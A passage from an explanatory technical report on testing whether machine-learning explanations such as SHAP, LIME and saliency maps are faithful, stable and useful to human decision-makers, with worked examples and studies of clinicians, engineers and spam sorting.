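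Zheng and colleagues fine-tune the model once, on inputs with randomly chosen parts missing, and never delete more in the test than they did in the fine-tuning. Because the random deletions don't depend on any explanation, the fine-tuning can't favour one. To check their measure, they added increasing amounts of random error to an explanation method, so that each version should be worse than the last. Their measure recovered this order better than earlier ones did. However, the order is only correct if the original explanation was good, because adding errors to a worthless explanation does not make it worse.

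*Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) adjusts each explanation method's scores for how much information its deletions are expected to remove, so that a method doesn't score better or worse merely because it deletes more. This makes comparisons fairer, but the altered texts may still be unlike anything in the training data.

### Randomising the model

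A simpler test is to damage the model and see whether the explanation changes. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, applied this to saliency maps, as attribution maps of images are usually called. They replaced a trained network's weights, the numbers it had learned, with random values, first all at once, then cumulatively, layer by layer, and then in one layer at a time with the rest unchanged. Each time, they compared the new map with the original. In a separate test, they trained a network on images with shuffled labels and compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

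*Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) reports that two methods failed: Guided Backpropagation, and Guided Grad-CAM, which combines Guided Backpropagation with a coarser map from a late layer of the network. Their maps did not depend on what the network had learned. If a map looks the same for a trained network and a random one, it can't help anyone find a fault in the trained network.

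Passing these checks proves much less. Software could swap the shares of the wall and vibration but otherwise explain the vessel model correctly. Every explanation would be wrong, but the software would pass because its explanations would change if someone randomised the formula's coefficients.

Failing may not be conclusive either. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that the results depend on the images used. If a picture contains one clear object, the maps for a trained and a random network may both follow its outline, even if the method does respond to the model. The study therefore used images that each contained several objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided Backpropagation and the plain gradient both passed on these tasks. They highlighted the object that mattered, and their maps for the trained network looked different from those for a random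 one. A failure on ordinary photographs is thus a reason to repeat the check on images of this kind before rejecting a method.

### Planting the right answer

Those tasks are benchmarks with planted ground truth, meaning that researchers build the data or the model so that they know what a correct explanation should contain. The snow behind the wolves in the photographs and the formulas in Sandia's tests served the same purpose.

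Such a benchmark is more reliable when researchers plant the answer in the model rather than in the data. Researchers who write the model's formula themselves know what it uses, but a model trained on data with a planted rule may have learned something else. In the sensor example, the data set's author would list $x_1$ and $x_2$ as the informative features, but the trained model uses $x_2$ and $x_3$, so the benchmark would mark a correct explanation wrong. The images with several objects are safer because a model can classify them accurately only by using the object that determines the label, though researchers still don't know which part of the object it uses.

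Retraining is not a reliable way to establish the correct answer that a fidelity test is checked against. In one experiment on artificial data, Smith and colleagues judged the importance of eight features by removing each one, retraining, and recording the change in accuracy. Two of the features were correlated, so a model retrained without one could use the other and lose little accuracy, even if the original model depended heavily on the removed feature.

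Success on a planted benchmark may also fail to transfer because the planted cases are easy. They tend to have few features and one clean rule, without the correlations and interactions that lowered fidelity in Sandia's tests. Passing them therefore only justifies a harder test, though failing them is strong evidence against a method.

### Whether the measures rank methods alike

If the measures all captured the same property, they would rank explanation methods in roughly the same order. *DocXEval* (2026), a study of explanations for models that interpret documents, checked this using rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and around 0 for unrelated ones. One fidelity measure had correlations of about 0.5 to 0.65 with others. Two showed no correlation with any of the rest.

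The measures may disagree because they test different claims, in which case the team should choose the one that fits its decision. Shanklin and colleagues cite work by Tomsett and colleagues, who applied reliability tests from psychology to measures for saliency maps and found that the measures did not capture the same notion of fidelity. Measures may also disagree because one or more of them is mostly noise. *DocXEval* suggests this for the two uncorrelated measures, which could not reliably tell methods apart. A team can check by repeating the measurement on fresh samples of cases. If a measure's ranking of the methods keeps changing, it is too noisy to use. If each measure's ranking stays the same but differs from the others, the measures are probably testing different things.

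Averaging the scores is a poor solution in either case, because the average of a relevant measure and an irrelevant one is less useful than the relevant one alone.

### An impossibility theorem

Better tests cannot fix an explanation that lacks the information the user needs. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that explanations from any complete and linear attribution method can lack this information. A method is complete if its shares meet SHAP's local accuracy condition, so they add up to the output's difference from the starting point. A method is linear if, when a model is a sum of separate terms, one for each feature, each feature's share depends only on its own term. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties.

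The theorem concerns a user who wants to know how the output would respond if one feature changed slightly. It rests on two assumptions:

- The feature can vary continuously around the case, and the starting point includes some values outside the small range that interests the user.
- The model comes from a rich enough family. For any behaviour close to the case, the family must include models that behave that way there and follow simple straight-line pieces elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size generally satisfy this.

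Suppose the user has to decide from the attribution alone whether the model behaves in one way (say, the output rises with the feature) or another (it falls). Let specificity be the user's chance of recognising a model of the first kind in the worst case, and sensitivity the same for the second kind. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that

$$\text{specificity} + \text{sensitivity} \le 1.$$

Someone who tosses a coin instead of reading the attribution gets $0.5 + 0.5 = 1$, so no way of reading the attribution is guaranteed to do better than guessing.

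Two invented models that use only temperature show why. Both predict a risk of 0.1 for a vessel at 0°C, the starting point, and 0.5 at 100°C, its current temperature.

| Temperature | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 0°C (starting point) | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 80°C | 0.42 | 0.70 |
| 90°C | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| 100°C (the case) | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Completeness requires temperature's share to be $0.5 - 0.1 = 0.4$ in both models. If the operator cools the vessel to 90°C, the risk falls to 0.46 under model A but rises to 0.60 under model B. The attribution of 0.4 is correct for both models, so the operator can't use it to decide whether to cool the vessel.

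This is a worst-case result, so it doesn't show whether real models usually behave this way. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten networks on each of eight standard data sets. They tested whether attributions could show which direction of change in a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to that feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Simpler local methods, including LIME and the plain gradient, sometimes did much better on tabular data, but every method was close to guessing on images.

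These findings don't contradict the study of lenders' tools. That study only compared SHAP's choice of features with other choices, in models that all predicted the same outcome from similar data. The theorem applies to a user who knows nothing about the model beyond the attribution, and a user with any reliable extra knowledge can do better than guessing.

All these methods still recover a linear model's behaviour exactly, and the plain gradient is still reliable for sufficiently small changes. Anyone who can run the model can also try a change directly, as the operator could by entering 90°C, but this can take many runs when the question covers a range of changes in several features. Bilodeau and colleagues give an example with ten features, such as ten pixels of a watermark, in a model whose output cannot change too abruptly. About 20,000 runs are enough to detect over 90% of the cases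 in which small changes to those features would noticeably affect the output, without any false alarms. That many runs would take a long time on a slow simulation but very little on most credit models.

### Agreement with radiologists

Medical studies often judge a saliency map by comparing it with the area a doctor would examine. Saporta and colleagues did this in a 2022 benchmark of seven saliency methods for chest X-rays. According to *In-Depth Evaluation of Saliency Maps for Interpreting Convolutional Neural Network Decisions*, Grad-CAM did best, but the maps from all seven methods differed significantly from the human benchmark.

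Comparing explanation maps with radiologists' markings measures the maps' plausibility. Suppose a network recognises pneumonia by a watermark that one hospital prints on its X-rays. A faithful map would highlight the watermark and score badly against the radiologists. A map that always highlighted the lungs would score much better but hide the fault. A gap between the maps and the experts could mean that the maps misrepresent the networks, that the networks relied on the wrong parts of the image, or both, and the comparison can't show which.

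Another study of chest X-rays, *Saliency-driven explainable deep learning in medical imaging*, measured the model's prediction score when only the parts of the image that a map ranked highest remained. Grad-CAM scored 0.594, below the 0.683 of a random map, although its maps looked more focused to the researchers. They concluded that people should use the measure with caution. Their visual impression is a weak reason for caution, since a focused map may still misrepresent the model. The random map's high score is a much better reason, because it suggests that something other than fidelity can raise the score.

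### An order for the checks

A team can begin with the checks that could rule out the measure or the method before it spends effort on detailed scores.

| Check | What a failure implies |
|---|---|
| Score a random ranking with the same measure | If it does about as well as the explanation, the score is not evidence. Either the explanation is uninformative or the measure can't detect its value. |
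| Randomise the model's weights and explain the same cases again | If the explanation hardly changes, it doesn't describe this model. For images with one clear object, repeat the check with several objects before rejecting the method. |
| Try the method on a model with a planted answer | If it misses a feature that the model certainly uses, don't rely on it for harder models. |
| Change the values that replace deleted features | If the ranking of explanations changes, the score depends on artificial inputs. Use values from real cases and report the range of results. |
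| Run the model on the changes that the decision concerns | If the explanation predicts them wrongly, reject it for this decision, whatever its other scores. |
| Compare the explanation with expert opinion | If it has passed the other checks and the experts still disagree with it, suspect the model before the explanation. |

ROAR isn't in the table because neither a good score nor a poor one would settle whether to use an explanation. A poor score may only mean that another feature carries the same information as the removed ones, and a good score may come from the shape of the map.

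A company that buys a closed model can't randomise its weights, but it can do most of the other checks if the supplier lets it run the model freely. Otherwise, the company can't test the explanations against the model and has to rely on the supplier's evidence, which it should ask to see before signing the contract.

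## Testing whether explanations are stable and methods agree

A fidelity score applies only to the explanations a team generated. If the team generates them again or uses different software, the new explanations may list different features. Four tests check for such changes, and a change means something different in each test.

| What the tester changes | What stays the same | What a changed explanation can mean |
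|---|---|---|
| The random seed | Model, case and method | The method drew too few samples |
| The case, slightly | Model and method | The model behaves differently there, or the method exaggerates a small difference |
| The model, by retraining it | Data, case and method | Several different models fit the data about equally well |
| The explanation method | Model and case | The methods answer different questions, or at least one is wrong |

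A seed is the number that starts a random number generator, so a new seed gives new random draws. Changing the seed doesn't change the model or the case, so any resulting difference in the explanation is noise. In the other tests, a different explanation may be correct.

### Measuring the difference between two explanations

People mostly read explanations as rankings. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used explanation methods at work. Of these, 21 called the set of top features the most critical piece of information, and 24 said that the numbers from different methods are not directly comparable. Testers therefore often compare ranks:

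$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_{i} d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}, \qquad O_k = \frac{|T_k \cap T'_k|}{k}.$$

The rank correlation $\rho$ falls to −1 when two explanations rank the features in opposite orders. In its formula, $n$ is the number of features and $d_i$ is the difference between feature $i$'s two ranks. The formula assumes no ties. The top-$k$ overlap $O_k$ is the number of features that appear in both explanations' top $k$, divided by $k$. Some studies instead use the Jaccard similarity, which divides the number of shared features by the number that appear in either list.

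Suppose a lender explains one refusal three times.

| Feature | Rank in run 1 | Rank in run 2 | Rank in run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debt payments | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Credit history | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Income | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Time at address | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| Length of employment | 5 | 4 | 3 |

Between runs 1 and 2, the squared differences add up to 4, so $\rho = 1 - 24/120 = 0.8$. Between runs 1 and 3, they add up to 8, so $\rho = 0.6$. But run 2 has a different top feature from run 1, while run 3 has the same top two in the same order. A lender that states one reason should therefore worry more about run 2, despite its higher correlation. For a lender that states three reasons, run 2 gives the same three features as run 1, while run 3 gives only two of them. The tester should set $k$ to the number of features that people will act on.

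### Repeating the method with new seeds

SHAP fills in absent features with values from a sample of other cases, called the background. In a fleet where a thin wall and vibration each occur independently in half the vessels, the shares SHAP assigns to these two features for the vessel that has both depend on which background vessel it is compared with.

| Background vessel | Wall's share | Vibration's share |
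|---|---|---|
| Sound wall, still | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Sound wall, vibrating | 0.8 | 0 |
| Thin wall, still | 0 | 0.6 |
| Thin wall, vibrating | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 0.325 | 0.225 |

Wall thickness ranks first on average, but a small background sample may happen to contain many thin-walled vessels with little vibration. Vibration ranks first in about 15% of runs with 25 random background vessels and about 2% with 100.

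Explanations of real models can be much less stable. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) explained each case five times with backgrounds of 100 rows, a size common in SHAP's official tutorials. For a neural network designed for tables, on a set of 45,000 credit records, the leading feature differed between two runs in 42.9% of comparisons. On two much smaller data sets, the usual leading feature ranked first in about 96% of runs. The numerical distance between two explanations did not reveal whether the leading feature had changed, because features with nearly equal shares can swap places after a tiny change. Explanations could be unstable even when the model's prediction was confident.

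If each case has one correct leading feature, the disagreement rate sets a minimum error rate. Two runs can only disagree if at least one of them is wrong. So if each run is wrong with probability $e$, and two runs disagree with probability $d$, then

$$d \le 2e, \qquad e \ge d/2.$$

A disagreement rate of 42.9% means that at least 21% of the explanations identified the wrong leading feature. The rate puts no upper limit on that share, because all the runs could identify the same wrong feature.

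Hwang and colleagues also tested a background made of cluster averages from K-Means, a common algorithm. It greatly reduced the variation between runs. But when they compared its explanations of a decision tree with explanations that used the whole training set as background, the top three features differed by more than their benchmark in 89% of comparisons, versus 6% for randomly drawn backgrounds. The averaged background is a different starting point, so its shares may be correct for that starting point but not for the one the user cares about.

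LIME has a similar trade-off. Bacevicius and Paulauskaite-Taraseviciene review several repairs in *Comparative Analysis of Surrogate Model Architectures for LIME for Intrusion Detection Enhancement*. DLIME replaces random sampling with a fixed selection from the nearest cluster of training data. Repeated runs then agree more, but the surrogate sometimes fits the model less well. S-LIME keeps adding samples until the explanation stabilizes. It takes longer, but it is the safer choice because it reduces the noise, whereas fixing the random seed makes repeated runs match without reducing it.

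### Changing the input slightly

To measure whether similar cases get similar explanations, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, use a local Lipschitz estimate, which is the largest change in the explanation per unit of change in the input:

$$\hat L(x) = \max_{x' \in B_\epsilon(x)} \frac{\lVert \phi(x) - \phi(x') \rVert}{\lVert x - x' \rVert}.$$

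Here $\phi(x)$ is the list of shares for case $x$, and $B_\epsilon(x)$ contains every input within a distance $\epsilon$ of it. A computer has to search for the worst $x'$ and may miss it, in which case the reported value is too low. For yes/no and other categorical features, where tiny changes make no sense, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola compare the case only with real neighbours in the test data. They use the measure to compare methods and set no ideal value.

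The result depends on the units of the features and on the scale of the shares. *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations* (2022) therefore compares percentage changes. Its relative input stability can be written as

$$\text{RIS}(x) = \max_{x'} \frac{\left\lVert \dfrac{\phi(x) - \phi(x')}{\phi(x)} \right\rVert}{\max\left( \left\lVert \dfrac{x - x'}{x} \right\rVert,\ \epsilon_{\min} \right)},$$

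where the divisions run feature by feature, $x'$ is a nearby input with the same predicted class, and $\epsilon_{\min}$ is a small number that prevents division by zero. Relative output stability puts the change in the model's output in the denominator, and relative representation stability uses the change in the model's internal values. Low scores mean stable explanations. Shares of zero need separate treatment, because a percentage change from zero is undefined.

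For a calculation, let wall thinning and vibration vary continuously between 0 and 1 in the vessel's formula. The plain gradient is then

$$\phi = (0.2 + 0.6b,\ \ 0.6a,\ \ 0).$$

At $a = b = 1$, the explanation gives 0.8 for the wall and 0.6 for vibration. If vibration drops to 0.9, the wall's figure becomes 0.74. The explanation changes by 0.06 and the input by 0.1, a ratio of 0.6. Any other change in $a$ and $b$ gives the same ratio, so the local Lipschitz value is exactly 0.6. If we leave out age, the relative input ratio for this change is $7.5\%/10\% = 0.75$. The risk falls from 0.90 to 0.84, so the relative output ratio is $0.075/0.06 = 1.25$.

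These values are above zero because the explanation faithfully reflects that the wall matters less when there is less vibration. Software that printed 0.8, 0.6 and 0 for every vessel would score a perfect zero on all three measures, but it would be wrong about a still vessel, where the wall's figure is only 0.2.

Relative output stability can even penalise a correct explanation heavily. If the wall is completely sound, the risk stays at 0.1 however much the vessel vibrates. But more vibration makes any thinning more dangerous, so the gradient for thinning correctly rises from 0.2 to 0.8. The score becomes enormous because the explanation changes a great deal while the output stays the same.

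*Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026) cites a definition that avoids part of this problem by requiring stability only when unimportant features change. The tester then needs to know which features are unimportant, and may have only the explanation to identify them.

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola found that explanations can change greatly in practice when the input barely changes. They altered a photograph of a dog almost invisibly, and the network still labelled it a bull mastiff, with a probability of 0.7307 instead of 0.7308, but the gradient map was remarkably different. The network may respond quite differently to further small changes in each of the two images, so the nearly identical outputs don't prove that the map was wrong. LIME and SHAP were generally less stable than gradient-based methods.

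Explanations also tend to be more stable when the model's output changes smoothly near the case, as Khan, Hill and colleagues (2022) show in *Analyzing Explainer Robustness via Probabilistic Lipschitzness of Prediction Functions*. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) proves that the Lipschitz value is at most $G/(2\sigma)$ for a variant of LIME and for SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input. Here $G$ is the model's largest gradient and $\sigma$ is the spread of the noise. An analyst can improve stability by adding more noise, but the explanation then describes a wider area and may miss what happens at the case itself.

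How stable an explanation needs to be depends on its purpose. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola suggest that a developer tracing a fault may want the explanation to include erratic influences, such as background noise in an image. Someone studying the phenomenon behind the data needs the influences that hold across similar cases.

### Retraining the model

Models with almost the same accuracy can work differently. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) defines the Rashomon set as all the models whose error is within a chosen relative tolerance of the lowest error found. Each retraining may produce a different member of this set. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) points out that even a perfectly faithful explanation describes only one arbitrary member.

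In the fleet where age always matches the wall, the vessel's formula $f$ and the altered formula $f^* = f + 0.5c(1-a)$ belong to the same set, although only $f^*$ uses age. Giving both formulas the same explanation would hide this difference.

That difference may show only when conditions change. *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2025) compared policies (models that choose a sequence of actions) that behaved identically in their original environment, although attributions showed that they relied on different features. When the environment changed, the policies no longer behaved alike. An evaluation can miss such differences if it scores every model's explanation against one fixed list of correct importances. *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (2026) shows that this scoring favours the same explanation even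 when models weigh the features differently.

In *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, Thackshanaramana (2026) trained four kinds of tree-based model and a logistic regression on 24 data sets, then compared their explanations only on cases that all five classified the same way. The models' average accuracies ranged from 79% to 83%. In 35.4% of 93,510 comparisons, the rank correlation between two models' SHAP values was below 0.5. The correlation averaged 0.68 between two tree-based models and 0.42 between a tree-based model and the regression. On the 20 data sets where the study checked the three top-ranked features, 76.8% of pairs differed in at least one.

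The evidence is too weak to establish Thackshanaramana's conclusion that the type of model causes the gap. The study used one version of SHAP for the trees and another for the regression, so the method may account for some of the difference. In a controlled test, pairs of tree-based models trained with different seeds had identical explanations. Thackshanaramana takes this as proof that training noise plays no part, but the software uses no random sampling at its default settings, so each pair was probably the same model trained twice. Training did involve chance for neural networks, and 34.4% of those pairs fell below 0.5. Hwang and colleagues found that retraining generally changed explanations more than new SHAP samples did on small data sets, and less on large ones.

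A team with several accurate models can compute the rank correlation between each pair's explanations of a given case, then average the results. In Thackshanaramana's data, the explanation from a further model agreed 89.2% of the time when this average exceeded 0.7, and 34.1% of the time when it was below 0.5. Other datasets would need their own thresholds.

Whether disagreement between models' explanations matters depends on the decision. A lender's refusal notice has to describe the model that refused the applicant, and it remains true even if another model would have given a different reason. But for an engineer who wants to know why steel vessels fail, a feature that ranks first in one accurate model and disappears in another is poor evidence of the cause.

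### Changing the explanation method

Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists, of whom 22 almost always used several explanation methods on the same prediction and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. Most counted it as disagreement if the methods gave different top features, ranked the top features in a different order, or gave them opposite signs.

The researchers then compared six methods: LIME, Kernel SHAP, the plain gradient, the gradient multiplied by the input, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad. They used four data sets of tables, text and images, and ran the sampling methods long enough for the results to settle, so random noise should have little effect on the findings.

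- For a neural network that predicted COMPAS risk groups from seven features, 14 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations on some defendants.
- For news articles, most pairs put the same word in the same position less than 10% of the time among their top 11 words.
- For photographs, LIME and Kernel SHAP had a correlation of 0.90 when they ranked whole regions. Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which ranked single pixels, had one of 0.001.

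In a further study, 25 people from universities and companies, 12 of whom had also given interviews, saw five pairs of explanations that the researchers had picked because they conflicted. Of the reasons participants gave for choosing one method over the other, 33% concerned a method's theory or publication date, 32% were that one explanation fitted intuition better, and 23% were that LIME and SHAP suit tabular data. An explanation that fits intuition is plausible, but it may not be faithful to the model. Participants chose Kernel SHAP in 66.7% of the disagreements that involved it.

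Fourteen participants had met conflicts between explanation methods in their own work. Seven of them relied on personal rules of thumb, such as a favourite method, and five had no clear way to decide. Only two proposed measuring something like fidelity. The sample is small, and participants came through groups interested in explainability, so they may know more about these methods than most users.

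Agreement between methods is also weak evidence. LIME and SHAP both usually assume that features are independent, as Smith and colleagues note, so both can be wrong in the same way. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) gives developers a way to control how much explanation methods disagree when they train a model, so a high agreement score may reflect the training target. *Disagreement amongst counterfactual explanations* (2024) warns that people can also deliberately manipulate explanations.

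### Two correct Shapley values for one vessel

Methods can disagree without any error or random noise. Suppose again that wall and vibration are independent coin flips and that age always matches the wall. A Shapley value needs an output for every group $S$ of known features, and there are two common ways to define it:

$$v_{\text{int}}(S) = \mathbb{E}_Z\bigl[f(x_S, Z_{\text{rest}})\bigr], \qquad v_{\text{cond}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\bigr].$$

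The interventional version sets the known features and fills in the rest from random vessels $Z$. The conditional version averages only over vessels that share the known features. For the vessel with all three features, the two versions differ in just two rows.

| Known features | Interventional | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Wall | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Vibration | 0.50 | 0.50 |
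| Age | 0.35 | 0.60 |
| Wall, vibration | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Wall, age | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Vibration, age | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| All three | 0.90 | 0.90 |

In the interventional column, age never changes the output, so its share is 0. The wall adds 0.25 if it comes before vibration and 0.40 if it comes after. Each happens in half of the orders, so the wall's share is the average, 0.325. Vibration adds 0.30 after the wall and 0.15 before it, so its share is 0.225.

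In the conditional column, age and wall carry the same information. The wall adds 0.25 in the two orders where it comes first, 0.40 in the one order where only vibration precedes it, and nothing in the three where age does. Its share is

$$\frac{2(0.25) + 0.40 + 3(0)}{6} = 0.15,$$

and age gets the same by symmetry. Vibration adds 0.15 in the two orders where it comes first and 0.30 in the other four, so its share is 0.25.

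The top feature has changed from the wall to vibration, and age has gained credit even though the model doesn't use it. With wall and age tied, the rank correlation is 0. Any test of agreement would show a serious conflict, even though both sets of shares are exact.

Interventional values show which inputs the model's output responds to, so an auditor checking whether age enters the calculation needs these. Conditional values show how much knowing each fact helps predict the output for a vessel from this fleet. They suit an inspector who has only the age records and wants to predict which vessels the model will condemn.

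The conditional values of $f^*$ are the same as those of $f$, because the two formulas agree on every vessel in the fleet. These values therefore cannot show that $f^*$ uses age. The interventional values of $f^*$ are 0.20 for the wall, 0.225 for vibration and 0.125 for age. The nonzero value for age shows that $f^*$ uses it, but the interventional values depend on outputs for old vessels with sound walls, which the fleet lacks.

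### When the tests conflict

An explanation may pass some of these tests and fail others, or be stable but unfaithful. If it wrongly predicts the effect of a repair the engineer is considering, its stability does not make it credible enough for that decision.

If new random seeds change the explanation, the team should draw more samples until the recommended action stops changing. Small changes in the numbers don't matter if every run leads to the same action. If computing time runs out before then, the team can report how often each feature ranked first, but it should not pick the run that looks most sensible. A single run over 9,000 cases took Hwang and colleagues about 24 hours on one graphics processor, so a large lender may have to repeat the runs on a random sample of refused applications.

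If a slight change in the input alters the explanation, the tester can make further small changes to both the original and the altered input and compare how the model responds. If it responds the same way around both inputs, the explanation method is at fault. If its responses differ, the explanations should differ too, and the team should ask whether it wants to rely on such an erratic model.

An explanation that changes after retraining can still accurately describe the deployed model. But the team has to repeat its tests whenever it deploys a new version, and it shouldn't present the leading feature as a cause of failure in real vessels.

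When methods conflict, turning each explanation into a prediction and testing it is better than taking a vote, because several methods that share an assumption can outvote the correct one. Suppose an engineer can make only one repair. She might read the interventional values as a reason to mend the wall and the conditional values as a reason to stop the vibration. Running the model for each repair settles the conflict, because only mending the wall returns the vessel to service. If she can't run the model, she should treat the conflict as unresolved and rely on the wall measurement and the vibration log instead.

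## Testing whether explanations improve people's decisions

An explanation can match the model and stay the same from run to run without improving anyone's decisions. People may ignore it, misread it, or treat it as a reason to accept whatever the model recommends. To find out whether an explanation helps, a team has to compare the decisions people make with and without it.

### Three conditions, with wrong advice included

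A good test compares the decisions people make without the model, with the model's output alone, and with both the output and the explanation. The difference between the last two is the effect of the explanation. Without the output-only condition, researchers can credit the explanation with a gain that came from the output. *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025) describes an experiment in which, when the AI was right, people predicted incomes more accurately with example-based explanations than with no AI help. That comparison alone can't show whether the examples or the AI's answers helped them.

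Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025), in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, ran all three conditions with ten UK clinicians, who estimated the age of a fetus from ultrasound images. On their own, the clinicians were off by 23.5 days on average. Seeing the model's estimate reduced this error to 15.7 days. Adding an explanation that compared parts of the image with images from the model's training reduced it to 14.3 days, but this further reduction was too small to distinguish from chance. Without the condition that showed only the estimate, the study would have seemed to show that an explainable model cuts the error by 9.2 days. The model on its own was off by only 9.4 days, so the clinicians would have been more accurate if they had used its estimates unchanged.

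All ten clinicians went through the stages in the same order, so practice may account for some of the improvement. A tester can avoid this by assigning people to conditions at random, or by having each person work through every condition in random order, with different cases in each.

The test cases must include some of the model's real mistakes, shown with the actual explanations the software produces for them. The correct answers must come from evidence other than the model, such as a later inspection. The participants should be the people who will use the explanations, and they should have their usual time and sources of information.

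### What overall accuracy can hide

Suppose engineers review 200 past cases in which a model recommended either withdrawing a pressure vessel or keeping it in service. Later inspections showed that the model was right in 160 of them. Because there are only two options, an engineer who overrides the model makes an error if the model was right and corrects one if it was wrong.

| | Output only | Output and explanation |
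|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted | 136 of 160 (85%) | 152 of 160 (95%) |
| Right advice overridden | 24 | 8 |
| Wrong advice accepted | 16 of 40 (40%) | 26 of 40 (65%) |
| Wrong advice overridden | 24 | 14 |
| Correct decisions | 160 of 200 (80%) | 166 of 200 (83%) |

The explanations raise accuracy by three points, but the engineers now accept 26 errors instead of 16. If accepting wrong advice costs ten times as much as needlessly overriding right advice, the total cost rises from

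$$16 \times 10 + 24 = 184 \qquad\text{to}\qquad 26 \times 10 + 8 = 268.$$

The explanations reduce total harm only if accepting a model's error does less than 1.6 times as much harm as needlessly overriding a correct output, and in most high-consequence work the ratio is far higher.

Accuracy improves because the model is usually right. If $q$ is the share of cases in which it is right, and the explanations raise acceptance of right advice by $\Delta_R$ and of wrong advice by $\Delta_W$, then

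$$\text{change in accuracy} = q\,\Delta_R - (1 - q)\,\Delta_W = 0.8 \times 0.10 - 0.2 \times 0.25 = 0.03.$$

With a model that was right less than about 71% of the time, the same change in behaviour would make accuracy worse.

Researchers call the aim appropriate reliance. Nicolson and colleagues define it as relying on the model when it is better than the person and not when it is worse. Over-reliance means following a worse model, and under-reliance means ignoring a better one. When there are only two options, the rate of appropriate reliance equals accuracy, so here it also rises from 80% to 83% and doesn't show that people accepted more wrong advice. Testers should always report acceptance rates for right and wrong advice separately.

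The two rates can also show whether people have become better at telling good advice from bad. The odds of accepting right advice rise from 136:24 to 152:8, a factor of about 3.4, while the odds of accepting wrong advice rise by a factor of about 2.8. So the explanations mostly made the engineers more willing to accept any advice, and telling them to trust the model more might have had much the same effect.

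Tests often include too few cases in which the model is wrong. With 40 such cases in each condition, the 25-point rise in accepted errors has a 95% interval of roughly 4 to 46 points, assuming every decision is independent. If the model were right 95% of the time, 200 cases per condition would include only ten wrong ones, and the interval would run from a fall of 17 points to a rise of 67. Decisions made by the same engineer are not independent, so the true uncertainty is larger.

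A tester can include extra cases that the model gets wrong and then use the formula with the model's real value of $q$. But people may behave differently when they see a model fail often, so the tester should repeat the study with some participants who see errors at the realistic rate.

### Sandia's spam experiment

As part of the project that tested LIME and SHAP against known formulas, Smith and colleagues recruited 200 people online to sort 80 emails into spam and legitimate mail. Participants saw the sender, the subject line, whether the email had a link, attachment or photo, and the model's classification. For most emails they also saw three or seven features with importance values based on SHAP, in a graph or a table. The model was right 88% of the time for one group and 50% of the time for the other.

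The explanations made no difference to participants' overall accuracy. Participants were right about 57% of the time with the poor model and about 73% with the good one, whichever display they saw. Those with the good model would have reached 88% by accepting all of its verdicts.

When the good model let spam through, the explanations seemed to make the mistake harder to catch. Participants caught it most often when they saw only the verdict, and three of the four displays made them significantly less likely to catch it. Smith and colleagues therefore urge caution about giving people detailed explanations from accurate models in high-consequence work.

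The evidence for this effect is weak. Each participant saw only one missed spam email per display, and the effect appeared in follow-up comparisons. The experimenters also created wrong advice by reversing a correct verdict while leaving the features and their importance unchanged. A model that actually mistakes spam for legitimate mail would produce a different explanation. The participants were probably novices and never saw the text of the emails, so security staff might do better.

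### Why ratings and proxy tasks are weak substitutes

Asking people whether they like or trust an explanation is much easier than measuring their decisions, but trust ratings may not reflect a model's accuracy. In the spam experiment, trust scores averaged 29.4 out of 40 for the model that was right half the time and 29.2 for the one that was right 88% of the time. People followed about three quarters of the advice from either model. Each group saw only one model and got no feedback on its answers, so participants, like many real users, had little chance to learn how good the model was.

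Explanations can also raise people's confidence without clearly improving their accuracy. Nicolson and colleagues found that explanations increased the clinicians' confidence in their estimates from 3.33 to 3.39 on a five-point scale. That increase was statistically significant, but the improvement in accuracy was not.

The evidence is mixed on whether people know when an explanation has helped them. In the ultrasound study, the clinicians who called the explanations helpful were generally those whose errors had fallen. But Nicolson and colleagues cite earlier work by Nagendran and colleagues, in which clinicians' ratings of usefulness were unrelated to how much the explanations influenced their prescriptions. Even accurate ratings come too late to help choose who should be given explanations, and nothing Nicolson and colleagues knew about the clinicians beforehand, including their experience,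 predicted who would benefit.

Satisfaction ratings can help a team choose between explanation displays. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment in which 118 people rated counterfactual explanations higher than LIME and another attribution method for understanding, trust and satisfaction. The participants were not clinicians, and higher ratings don't show that a clinician would make better diagnoses with counterfactuals.

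A proxy task replaces the real decision with an easier one. In the most common proxy task, which researchers call simulatability, people predict the model's output from its explanation. An engineer who had memorised the vessel's formula would get a perfect score, because she could predict every output, including those that were wrong about real vessels. She couldn't identify those errors from the formula alone and would need other evidence, such as a wall measurement. The task can still help diagnose failure, because people who can't predict the model even with an explanation probably haven't understood it.

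### Explanations that analysts did not open

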